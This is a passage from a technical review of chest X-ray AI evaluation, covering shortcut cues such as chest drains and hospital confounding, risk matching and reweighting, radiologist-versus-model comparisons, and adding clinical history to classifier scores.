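The last row is the hardest test, because a model that relies on the drain would get the wrong answer. Rueckel and colleagues credit the final prototype's improvement to its training films, on which annotators had outlined every pneumothorax. An outline shows the network where the disease is, so it might suppress shortcuts that nobody has identified. But the earlier prototype already had outlines for 47% of its positive films, and the final one also trained on films from several other hospitals. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the outlines from that of the new films.

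Films with a drain but no pneumothorax are rare in some datasets. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) had only 16 such films in their test set, so they made 628 more with an image-generating model. One mask marked the pneumothorax for removal and another protected the drain. An ordinary classifier was right on 93.3% of the real test films but only 17.9% of the edited ones, because it still reported a pneumothorax on the rest.

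Bad editing could also cause such a collapse, for example by leaving traces of the pneumothorax. To check this, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a model that had also learned to outline pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so bad edits are unlikely to be the main cause. Edited films still need checking, because an edit can make the requested change but also alter another finding or move a device (*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, 2026).

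A model's reliance on chest drains can also look like sex bias. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently by sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that men and women had drains at different rates, and that the performance gap was no longer significant once the data were balanced for drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) samples the same mix of findings and labels for every demographic group to guard against the same mistake.

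### Finding subgroups that nobody recorded

Pneumothorax patients without drains were a hidden subgroup because the dataset had no label for them and the overall score masked the model's poor performance on them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe ways to find such groups. If developers already suspect a subgroup, they can label it in the test set. For example, a hip-fracture model with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% found only 90.0% of subtle fractures. Reviewing errors can reveal a group that nobody suspected, as it did with the drains, but only if the reviewer notices the pattern.

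The third way is to have a program group films that the network represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the films in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The method didn't separate a set of limb X-rays into useful groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that the method can fail because training pushes a network to ignore nuisance variation, so the feature that defines a subgroup may be missing from the network's representation of the film.

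Once developers know that drains matter, they can train a second network to label them. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%. The one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 films, so the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. Missed drains put easy cases in the "no drain" group, which makes the model look less dependent on drains than it is.

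### Hospitals and scanners

A network can use clues that people overlook, as well as visible ones such as a drain. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to identify the hospital system a chest film came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of test films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. One clue was the metal token that technicians use to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

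Knowing which hospital a film came from helps predict its label because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, and its labelling program also counted pneumonia when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, regardless of what the lungs show, has an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

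That figure follows from the definition of AUROC. About 91% of the positive films come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the negative films come from the NIH. In a random pair of one positive and one negative film, there is a 73% chance that the positive is from Mount Sinai and the negative is from the NIH, and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. There is a 25% chance that both films come from the same hospital, and these pairs are ties, which count as half right. Adding 73% and half of 25% gives about 86%.

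A pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's films and 0.733 on the NIH's. Combining hospitals with different rates of disease can therefore produce a higher AUROC than the model achieves at any one of them.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how they divided the cases between the hospitals. They then tested each model on new films from the same two hospitals and on films from Indiana.

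| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The unequal rates raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it elsewhere, as expected if the networks had learned to recognise the hospital. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana films were positive. Pooling data from hospitals may also help. The model trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.815 in Indiana, while models trained on one hospital each scored 0.725 and 0.756, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

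The problem remains even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 Mount Sinai films came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency films were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so differences between the scanners could help predict the diagnosis.

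Testing a model at an outside hospital can reveal that it relies on local clues such as these. It may not reveal that the model relies on drains, because doctors everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax.

### Matching patients

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that their models could predict all 20 variables they tried from hip X-rays better than chance. These included the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the request as a priority (0.79). To remove such clues, they matched each film showing a fracture with a fracture-free film from a patient in similar circumstances.

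| Films matched on | AUROC for hip fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner and other care variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone, which many public datasets record, would not have revealed the problem. Going from random selection to full matching changed the comparison films but not the fractures, so sensitivity stayed almost the same (75% to 74%), while specificity fell from 77% to 37%.

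However, this was a weak model. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, and reduced the network's output for each film to ten numbers before training the final step. This may have erased fine fracture lines, leaving the model little to use except context. When they repeated the test on a stronger model by Gale and colleagues, which used a much higher-resolution view of the hip joint, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, though they also had fewer variables to match on. The experiment shows that a model can reach an AUROC of 0.78 with no measurable ability to detect the disease, but not that this is typical.

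### Three tests using earlier notes

*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, by Andrew Wang, Jiashuo Zhang and Michael Oberst, uses patients' medical histories for matching and two other tests. Each test uses an estimate of how likely a label was before the X-ray was taken. The researchers made this estimate from the discharge summaries of earlier hospital admissions, excluding everything from the current one. Language models turned the summaries into lists of numbers, and a simpler classifier used these to predict each label. The image model was a standard 121-layer network, trained on 167,291 images from MIMIC-CXR and tested on 20,770 from other patients.

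The notes alone predicted oedema with an AUROC of 0.75 and pneumonia with 0.59. In a version based on word counts, the most useful word for oedema was "Lasix", a drug that removes excess fluid, and for lung lesions it was "metastatic". The fracture classifier also used less meaningful features, including the number 18 and two times of day.

The table gives AUROCs for five of the 13 labels. "Low risk" and "high risk" are the quarters of the test films with the lowest and highest probabilities according to the notes.

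| Label | Notes alone | Image model, all films | Low risk | High risk | Matched | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Pneumonia | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

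#### Stratifying by risk

The simplest test is to score the image model separately in each risk group. For seven of the 13 labels, including oedema, its AUROC was significantly lower in the high-risk quarter than in the low-risk quarter. The differences for pneumonia and pneumothorax were not significant. A cruder split, by whether the earlier notes mentioned the condition, showed a similar pattern, and the difference was significant for three labels.

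A higher rate of disease doesn't by itself lower AUROC. If AUROC is lower among high-risk patients, either their films are harder to tell apart or context helps the model less when all the patients are at high risk.

The pattern in sensitivity reverses if every patient has the same threshold. These are the figures for oedema:

| | Low-risk quarter | High-risk quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, separate thresholds (95% specificity in each group) | 60% | 30% |
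| Sensitivity, one threshold (95% specificity overall) | 25% | 52% |
| Specificity, one threshold | 99% | 87% |

High-risk patients tend to get higher scores whether or not they have oedema. With a single threshold for all patients, the model therefore detects a larger share of oedema cases in the high-risk group, but it also wrongly flags 13% of those without oedema, compared with 1% in the low-risk group. The model is worse at distinguishing high-risk patients with oedema from those without it, even though sensitivity alone would suggest that it works best in this group.

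The higher scores aren't necessarily a mistake, since these patients are at greater risk. But the shared threshold is too strict for low-risk patients. The model detects only 25% of their oedema cases at that threshold, and would detect 60% at a lower one that gave false alarms in 5% of low-risk patients.

#### Matching on risk

For the second test, Wang, Zhang and Oberst paired each positive film with a negative film whose notes implied almost the same risk. In the resulting set, the notes can't distinguish positives from negatives, and neither can a visual clue that reflects only what is in the notes. The image model's AUROC fell significantly for all 13 labels, including a drop from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax.

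As in the hip-fracture experiment, matching kept essentially all the positive films and changed which negatives were included. It excluded most low-risk negatives because there were few low-risk positives to pair them with.

#### Reweighting

The third test keeps every film but changes how much each one counts. The aim is to estimate how the model would score in a population where the notes don't predict the label. In that population, risk levels (C) and labels (Y) would be as common as they are now, but independent of each other. Films (X) with a given label and risk would look the same as before. The original data and the target population are then

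P(X | Y, C) × P(Y | C) × P(C) and P(X | Y, C) × P(Y) × P(C)

Dividing the second by the first gives the weight for each film:

w = P(Y) / P(Y | C)

Suppose 10% of patients have the condition. A positive film gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25, if the patient's notes implied a 40% risk, and 0.10 / 0.02, or 5, if they implied a 2% risk. A negative film gets 0.90 / 0.60, or 1.5, at 40% risk and 0.90 / 0.98, or 0.92, at 2%. Cases therefore count more when the diagnosis is surprising given the notes.

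The next table applies matching and reweighting to 1,900 invented patients, 400 with a 40% risk and 1,500 with a 2% risk.

| Risk from notes | Label | Patients | Matched set | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Positive | 160 | 160 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 40% | Negative | 240 | 160 | 1.5 | 360 |
| 2% | Positive | 30 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| 2% | Negative | 1,470 | 30 | 0.92 | 1,350 |

Before any adjustment, the notes alone have an AUROC of 0.85. Matching and reweighting each reduce it to 0.5 because they give the two risk groups the same share of positives, which is half in the matched set and 10% in the reweighted one. However, high-risk patients make up 84% of the matched set but only 21% of the reweighted one, the same as in the original population.

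In a weighted AUROC, each pair of a positive and a negative film counts in proportion to the product of their weights. A low-risk positive paired with a high-risk negative has a weight of 5 × 1.5, or 7.5, while a high-risk positive paired with a low-risk negative has a weight of about 0.23. Pairs in which context would mislead the model therefore count about 33 times as much as pairs in which context would help.

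In the real data, reweighting lowered the image model's AUROC for every label, but the drop was significant for only six. For pneumothorax, AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The method depends on accurate probabilities from the notes. If the risk estimated from the notes is 2% but the true risk is 4%, a positive film gets a weight of 5 when it should get 2.5.

### Reliance on context or harder films

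Wang, Zhang and Oberst leave two explanations open. The model may rely on clinically irrelevant visual clues that correlate with a high-risk history. Or high-risk patients without the condition may have X-rays that really are harder to tell from positive ones, for example because of other disease.

The difference between the matched and reweighted results suggests that harder films are the main cause of the drop in AUROC. Both methods stop the notes from predicting the label, so a model that relied on context should lose roughly the same amount under each. For pneumothorax, AUROC fell by 2 points with reweighting and 16 with matching. The two test sets differ mainly in their mix of patients, and the matched set has far more high-risk ones. This isn't conclusive, because errors in the estimated probabilities may leave some of the link between notes and label in place after reweighting, whereas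 matching only requires the estimates to be similar.

Harder high-risk films don't seem to fully explain the drop in AUROC after matching either. For pneumonia, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.71 in all three risk groups, yet it was 0.62 in the matched set. One possible reason is that the matching procedure, as described, doesn't require the two films to come from different patients. Films from the same admission share the same earlier notes and therefore the same estimated risk, so the algorithm would be likely to pair them. The test would then often compare a patient on a day when the report mentions pneumonia with the same patient on a day when it doesn't. The two films could look almost identical, especially if the radiologist left an unchanged finding out of the second report. Repeating the matching with one film per patient would show whether this matters.

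A further experiment would help show whether the model's accuracy fell on the matched films because it had relied on context or because those films are harder to read. Radiologists would read the original and matched test films without the history, and researchers would score both the radiologists and the model against CT or another standard that doesn't come from the reports. If the radiologists' accuracy fell as much as the model's, the matched films would be harder. If only the model's accuracy fell, the model was probably using a clue that the radiologists weren't.

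The other experiment would edit the suspected clue and leave the disease unchanged, for instance by erasing a drain from an X-ray that shows a pneumothorax. A large change in the model's score would be direct evidence that it relies on the drain. Both explanations could be true, so it would be best to run both experiments. The editing experiment requires knowing which clue to change, but Wang, Zhang and Oberst didn't link the risk in the notes to any visible feature.

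Their results are least informative about pneumonia, because the old notes barely predict it and matching on them controls for very little of the context. A pneumonia model could depend heavily on signs that the patient is in intensive care and still lose little performance in these tests. The data also come from one hospital and include only patients with earlier admissions.

### When a visible tube is fair evidence

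Using a tube in the image isn't always a mistake. Like the breathing tube that helps a classifier weigh an opacity, a drain carries real information. Leaving out patients with pneumothoraces on both sides, 63% of those with a drain in Rueckel and colleagues' test set had a pneumothorax, compared with 8% of those without. (These rates are higher than in ordinary practice because the researchers deliberately included many pneumothoraces.)

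A program that gave every patient with a drain a 63% chance of pneumothorax and everyone else 8% would be perfectly calibrated on that test set, but of little use to a doctor. It couldn't identify untreated patients who need a drain. It also couldn't detect whether the air had gone from a patient who already had one, which a doctor needs to know before removing the drain. A drain is fair evidence only if the model can also detect the pneumothorax when the drain doesn't help.

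Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system can benefit from clues about the patient and the hospital, whether or not anyone knows it uses them. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's history may count the same evidence twice when using the model's output. The researchers simulated this by combining their hip-fracture model's output with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the same facts together. The difference is small, but double counting mainly makes probabilities too extreme, which AUROC may not reflect.

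Some clues are also more stable than others. The link between a scanner and pneumonia can disappear when the hospital buys new equipment, whereas a drain will still show that someone has treated the patient. Developers can train a model to ignore a clue they distrust. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this with the direction of the X-ray beam, which often differs between portable and standard films, and the model performed better at outside hospitals. The drawback is that beam direction may also indicate how ill the patient is.

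A model can also rely on other findings on the film. *RoentMod* (2025) suggests that a network trained on several conditions may use one as a substitute for another. For example, an effusion is reasonable evidence for pneumonia, but a model that detected only the effusion would miss pneumonia in patients without one.

In each case, the developer can test the model with the clue held constant. For drains, this means calculating one AUROC for patients who have a drain and another for patients who don't. Both groups include people with and without a pneumothorax, and the presence of a drain can't raise the AUROC within either group.

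## Comparing a model with radiologists fairly

Developers often describe a good chest X-ray model as "radiologist-level". The claim depends on both the model and the information the researchers gave the radiologists. In the comparisons that made the phrase famous, the radiologists had neither the patient's history nor any earlier films.

### CheXNet and its four radiologists

*Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017) is Stanford University's announcement of CheXNet. The headline's claim is based on a test with 420 films from ChestX-ray14. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, marked each film for all fourteen conditions. They knew nothing about the patients or how common each condition was in the set.

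Rajpurkar and colleagues had no independent evidence of who had pneumonia, so they scored the readers against each other. They had five sets of answers, one from each of four radiologists and one from CheXNet. For each set, they calculated F1 against each of the other four as the truth, then averaged the four scores.

| Reader | Mean F1 for pneumonia | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 0.383 | 0.309 to 0.453 |
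| Radiologist 2 | 0.356 | 0.282 to 0.428 |
| Radiologist 3 | 0.365 | 0.291 to 0.435 |
| Radiologist 4 | 0.442 | 0.390 to 0.492 |
| Average of the four | 0.387 | 0.330 to 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 | 0.387 to 0.481 |

CheXNet's lead over the radiologists' average was barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.084. Gichoya and Borstelmann identify Radiologist 4, who scored slightly higher than CheXNet, as the thoracic specialist. The claim that CheXNet outperformed radiologists therefore holds for the average of one specialist and three non-specialists, but not for the specialist.

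These scores measure agreement between readers, so a radiologist who correctly spotted pneumonias that the others missed would have scored lower for doing so. F1 is the same whichever of two readers counts as the truth, because swapping them only turns missed cases into false alarms and vice versa. The average F1 between two radiologists, calculated from the table, was about 0.37, compared with 0.435 between CheXNet and a radiologist. (The first figure is 0.39 if the radiologists' scores leave out CheXNet's answers, as Gichoya and Borstelmann describe the method.) On average, CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. That could happen if CheXNet had learned something like the average opinion of the many radiologists whose reports supplied its training labels.

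The radiologists agreed poorly, with an F1 of 0.37. For every film that both readers called pneumonia, there were more than three that only one of them did. Some of these disagreements may have been differences in wording, since a reader could also choose "consolidation" or "infiltration" for the same white area. Rajpurkar and colleagues list the missing history as a limitation. They explain that when a patient has a fever and cough, "pneumonia" is the appropriate term where a radiologist might otherwise use a less specific one.

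In an earlier version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues made a stronger claim. They used the majority vote of three radiologists as the truth and reported that CheXNet beat the average radiologist on both sensitivity and specificity. Gichoya and Borstelmann say this scoring was unfair to the radiologists, and that Oakden-Rayner praised the Stanford team for correcting it. Oakden-Rayner also objected to how people described the result. Stanford's headline used the word "diagnosing", but according to the trade publication Practical Patient Care, Oakden-Rayner thought the paper had been careful to claim only the detection of pneumonia on X-rays, which is not the same as diagnosing the disease.

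### CheXNeXt and a separate reference panel

The next test, in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), used one group of radiologists to set the reference standard and another to compare with the model. Three chest specialists labelled 420 films, and their majority vote was the reference standard. The study then compared nine other radiologists, three of them senior residents, with CheXNeXt, a successor to CheXNet that averages the outputs of ten networks. The table gives AUROCs for six of the fourteen conditions.

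| Condition | Radiologists | CheXNeXt | 99.6% interval for CheXNeXt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.003 to 0.101 |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | −0.087 to 0.125 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.940 | 0.944 | −0.040 to 0.051 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.113 to −0.007 |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.508 to −0.003 |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.236 to −0.055 |

CheXNeXt did significantly better than the radiologists on atelectasis and significantly worse on cardiomegaly, emphysema and hernia. It did not differ significantly on the other ten conditions, which the paper counts as radiologist-level performance. But the result for pneumonia is compatible with anything from CheXNeXt being 0.087 worse to it being 0.125 better. To show that a model is as good as radiologists, researchers should decide in advance how large a deficit would be acceptable and then show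 that the confidence interval excludes anything worse.

The radiologists' AUROCs are also less certain than they look. The readers gave only yes/no answers, so Rajpurkar and colleagues had to estimate a curve from nine pairs of sensitivity and specificity.

The choice of labels made the radiologists look worse at finding masses. They marked 49.5% of the masses, compared with CheXNeXt's 75.4%, partly because they often chose "nodule" when the panel had chosen "mass". When the researchers merged the two labels, the figures were 66.7% for the radiologists and 72.3% for CheXNeXt, so the gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 6.

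The task also differed from the radiologists' ordinary work. They had to mark every finding, however unimportant, and spent an average of 34 seconds on each film. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that atelectasis, the one condition on which CheXNeXt outperformed the radiologists, is not always clinically important. Radiologists who usually leave it out of their reports may therefore have missed some of it.

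### What a test without history measures

When neither the radiologists nor the model has the patient's history, the test measures how well each interprets the image. That is a reasonable way to compare them on the position of a breathing tube, where the history adds little. On pneumonia, the test withholds information that radiologists would normally use and an image-only model would not. Since history usually helps radiologists, the test probably underestimates how well they do at work.

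If the reference panel also lacks the history, the test can't detect this loss. The panel would give the same label to identical films from the well patient and the feverish patient in the earlier example, so the test would count an error against a radiologist who knew about the fever and correctly gave different answers.

### Design choices and their effects

| Design choice | Effect on the comparison |
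|---|---|
| Neither side gets history or earlier films | Compares image reading only |
| Only the radiologists get them | Resembles the use of an image-only model in practice, but mixes reading skill with the value of the extra information |
| The reference is a panel that saw only the film | Rewards agreement about appearance |
| The reference is CT | Counts abnormalities that may be invisible on the film |
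| The reference is the final diagnosis | Favours whoever has the history, especially if the diagnosis depends on it |
| The test set has an unusually high share of diseased patients | Raises F1 and positive predictive value |
| The task is a diagnosis, not a finding | Makes the history matter more |

When CT is the reference, researchers have to decide whether to count abnormalities that the film doesn't show. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, tested two commercial tools on 1,707 films with a CT scan taken within two weeks. Of 3,573 abnormalities on CT, 44.6% were not visible on the film or were too minor to count. For nodules the share was 75%, or 588 of 783. A tool that found 80% of the other 195 nodules would have a sensitivity of 80% if only those were counted, but 20% if all 783 were. Ardalı Düzgün and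 colleagues left out the 588. Their radiologists had the CT result when they judged visibility, which can make a faint nodule seem more obvious than it would have without the scan.

Case mix also has a large effect. The CheXNeXt test set included at least 50 films with each original label, so at least 12% had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of ChestX-ray14. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would have an F1 of 0.63 at 12% prevalence but only 0.16 at 1.2%. Curated sets may also contain clearer cases, which would raise sensitivity and specificity. *Navigating the Spectrum* cites a review of 59 papers on pneumonia detection with a pooled sensitivity of 0.98 and specificity of 0.94, and attributes such high figures partly to curated data.

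A comparison can also be uneven when radiologists have more images than the model. In *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application*, the radiologists' written reports had a sensitivity of 0.88 for pleural effusion, compared with 0.74 for the AI tool. The radiologists may have found more small effusions because they also had side views, which the tool did not use.

### Commercial tools against ordinary reports

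Plesner and colleagues compared four commercial tools with the reports radiologists had written in their normal work, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023). The X-rays came from 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals, and 72 radiologists had written the reports. Two thoracic radiologists set the reference standard using each patient's earlier and later images, and a third settled disagreements.

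The tools missed about as much as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. When a tool reported a pneumothorax, it was right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for the radiologists. When a tool reported airspace disease (white areas caused by pneumonia or oedema, for example), it was right only 40% to 50% of the time.

False alarms were most common on films with many findings. Among patients without airspace disease, the tools' specificity was 85% to 96% when the film showed at most one finding and 27% to 69% when it showed four or more. A test set containing only films with few findings would not have revealed this drop.

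Some of the published examples suggest how earlier films could have helped. All four tools misclassified long-standing scarring in a 71-year-old man as airspace disease, and chronic blunting of the lung's lower corner in another patient as an effusion. A radiologist who could see the same appearance on an old film would have good reason to reject both findings. But Plesner and colleagues chose these examples because the reports were right and the tools were wrong, so the examples don't show how often such errors happen.

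The radiologists had the patients' histories and earlier X-rays and the tools did not, as Oxipit, which makes one of the tools, pointed out in its response to the study. The comparison shows how the tools performed against ordinary practice, which a hospital needs to know before letting one work alone, but it can't show how much of the radiologists' advantage came from the extra information. The results also apply only to the versions tested, which Diagnostic Imaging lists as Annalise Enterprise CXR 2.2, SmartUrgencies 1.24, ChestEye 2.6 and AI-Rad Companion 10.

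### An image-only model that beat the reports

An image-only model can write better reports than radiologists' ordinary ones. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested five vision-language models by having them write reports from chest films. The 478 patients had come to a Korean emergency department with a fever or respiratory symptoms and had a CT scan the same day. Three thoracic radiologists graded the reports without knowing who or what had written them.

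The graders found an unacceptable and clinically significant error in 5.3% of their assessments of reports by AIRead, a commercial model, compared with 13.9% for the radiologists' reports and 16.8% to 43.0% for the other four models' reports. Those four models' reports also contained invented information that a single film can't provide, such as a comparison with an earlier film, in 5% to 17% of assessments, compared with 0.3% for AIRead.

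The comparison with CT gives a more mixed picture of AIRead's lead:

| Finding on CT | Found by radiologists | Found by AIRead | Radiologists' false alarms | AIRead's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 156 of 257 | 200 of 257 | 33 of 221 | 65 of 221 |
| Pleural effusion | 87 of 202 | 138 of 202 | 7 of 276 | 22 of 276 |
| Cardiomegaly | 16 of 75 | 65 of 75 | 7 of 403 | 89 of 403 |

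For lung opacity, AIRead found 44 more cases than the radiologists but raised 32 more false alarms, which could mostly reflect a lower threshold. For effusion, it found 51 more cases with only 15 more false alarms, which is better evidence of a real advantage. The cardiomegaly figures are weak evidence of what the radiologists could see, because their reports had a median length of five words and probably left out many enlarged hearts that the radiologists didn't think mattered.

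Several features of the study may have favoured AIRead. All the patients had a fever or respiratory symptoms, so their histories did less to distinguish them. Lim and colleagues also excluded 19 patients whose reports compared the film with an earlier one and two whose reports relied heavily on clinical information. These exclusions were few, but they were the reports in which context mattered most. A doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period. Two authors own shares in the company that makes AIRead, although another author with no ties to it controlled the data and analysis. Even so, the result is good evidence against assuming that a radiologist with the history will always beat a model without it.

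### Vision-language models in 2026

General vision-language models and specialist radiology systems can accept text as well as images, so researchers could test them with and without the patient's history. Most comparisons so far use only one of these conditions.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems yes/no questions about findings without giving the patient's history. The systems, whose weights anyone can download, included Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B. On 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems that used the image found about as many abnormalities as the radiologists, but wrongly answered "yes" in 40% to 49% of the cases without the finding.

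A second set of 80 films, all with the finding, shows why a test should also include cases without it. One model, LLaVA-Med-7B, scored 100% by answering "yes" every time. The three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, and a model that never received the images scored 84%.

The specialist systems do better, at least in their makers' tests. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) gave models a mock version of a British qualifying exam for radiologists. It had 16 papers, each with 25 abnormal X-rays, and just over half of the X-rays were of the chest. The table gives the results as of July 2026.

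| Model | Median score out of 125 | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ | 86.5 | 62.5% |
| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | 0% |

The average pass mark was 73.2, but no radiologists sat these exam papers, so the table doesn't compare the models with people directly. A language model marked the answers. Every case was abnormal, so the exam could not measure false alarms on normal films. Mall and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Harrison.Rad, ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and limited Claude's answers to 100 tokens (word fragments). Newer general models have come out since, and these scores should not be used to judge them.

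Mall and colleagues also cite an independent evaluation from 2025 that did include radiologists. Assessors rated reports by the previous version, Harrison.Rad 1, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, and radiologists' reports in 79.6%.

A few studies do give the models clinical information. Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot the same clinical form and films as three lung specialists. This is closer to how doctors work, but because the models and the specialists all had both the form and the films, agreement on the diagnosis can't show how much the films contributed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, set out to measure what clinical information adds, using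 diagnoses confirmed by tissue samples. But their models worked from written radiology reports, so the study tests how well models reason about findings, not how well they see them.

### A test with four arms

A fairer test would have radiologists and the model read the same films both with and without clinical context. These AUROCs are invented:

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
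| Radiologists | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Model | 0.82 | 0.84 |

In the table, the model beats the radiologists by 0.04 when neither has the context, loses by 0.04 when only the radiologists have it, and loses by 0.02 when both have it. Two papers could therefore report opposite results by choosing different comparisons. The context improves the radiologists' score by 0.08 and the model's by 0.02, but a test with only two arms could not measure both gains.

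An image-only classifier can't take a history as input, but the researchers can still get results for the fourth arm. They can use data from other patients to fit a simple statistical model that combines the classifier's output with facts such as temperature and recent surgery. Doing the same with the radiologists' ratings from the arm without context would help separate better reading of the film from the value of the history as evidence, as in the ultrasound example earlier.

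The study should use consecutive patients from the setting where the hospital would use the model, including those with normal films and those with several findings. Every arm with context should get the same information: the indication, the vital signs and blood results available at the time, and the earlier films. This information must not include anything recorded after the film, because a note that the patient then started antibiotics would give away the answer.

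Each radiologist should read half the films with clinical context and half without, then swap the two halves a few months later, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The radiologists should have full-resolution images and any side views they would normally use. If the model can't take side views, the researchers should also report results for patients who had only a frontal film.

Radiologists and models should both give a rating from 0 to 100, because yes/no answers force researchers to estimate an ROC curve, as they did for CheXNeXt. Ratings can be harder to get from models that answer in words because, as *CARE-X* (2026) notes, they give no probability on which to set a threshold. If a model can be downloaded, researchers can extract the probability it assigns to the word "yes". Lotfinia and colleagues did this, but the probabilities were badly calibrated. If only yes/no answers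 are available, researchers should report sensitivity and specificity together.

The test also needs two reference standards. For findings, a panel could use the film and a CT scan, if available, and record separately which abnormalities the film shows. For diagnoses, a second panel could use the whole medical record, including later tests, but not the answers from any of the four arms. If that panel counts a fever as evidence of pneumonia, the arms given clinical context will have an advantage, so the researchers should also report results for patients whose diagnosis was independently confirmed.

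Such a test would have to be large. Estimating a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 246 patients with the disease. If 10% of patients have it, the test needs about 2,460 patients, nearly six times the number of films in the CheXNet test.

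## Giving the model the patient's history

A developer can use the patient's history to adjust an image-only classifier's score, feed it into the network along with the X-ray, or give it to a vision-language model as text. Adjusting the score needs the least data and is the easiest to check. Models built the other two ways can learn how a fever changes the meaning of a particular opacity, but they can also learn to copy an answer already written on the imaging request.

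### Correcting the score afterwards

The simplest correction applies Bayes' rule to the classifier's output. Let p be that output, π the share of patients with the disease in the population for which the classifier is calibrated, and q this patient's own pre-test probability. Dividing the odds of p by the odds of π leaves only the evidence from the film, and multiplying by the odds of q adds the history:

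corrected odds = [p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)] / [π / (1 − π)]

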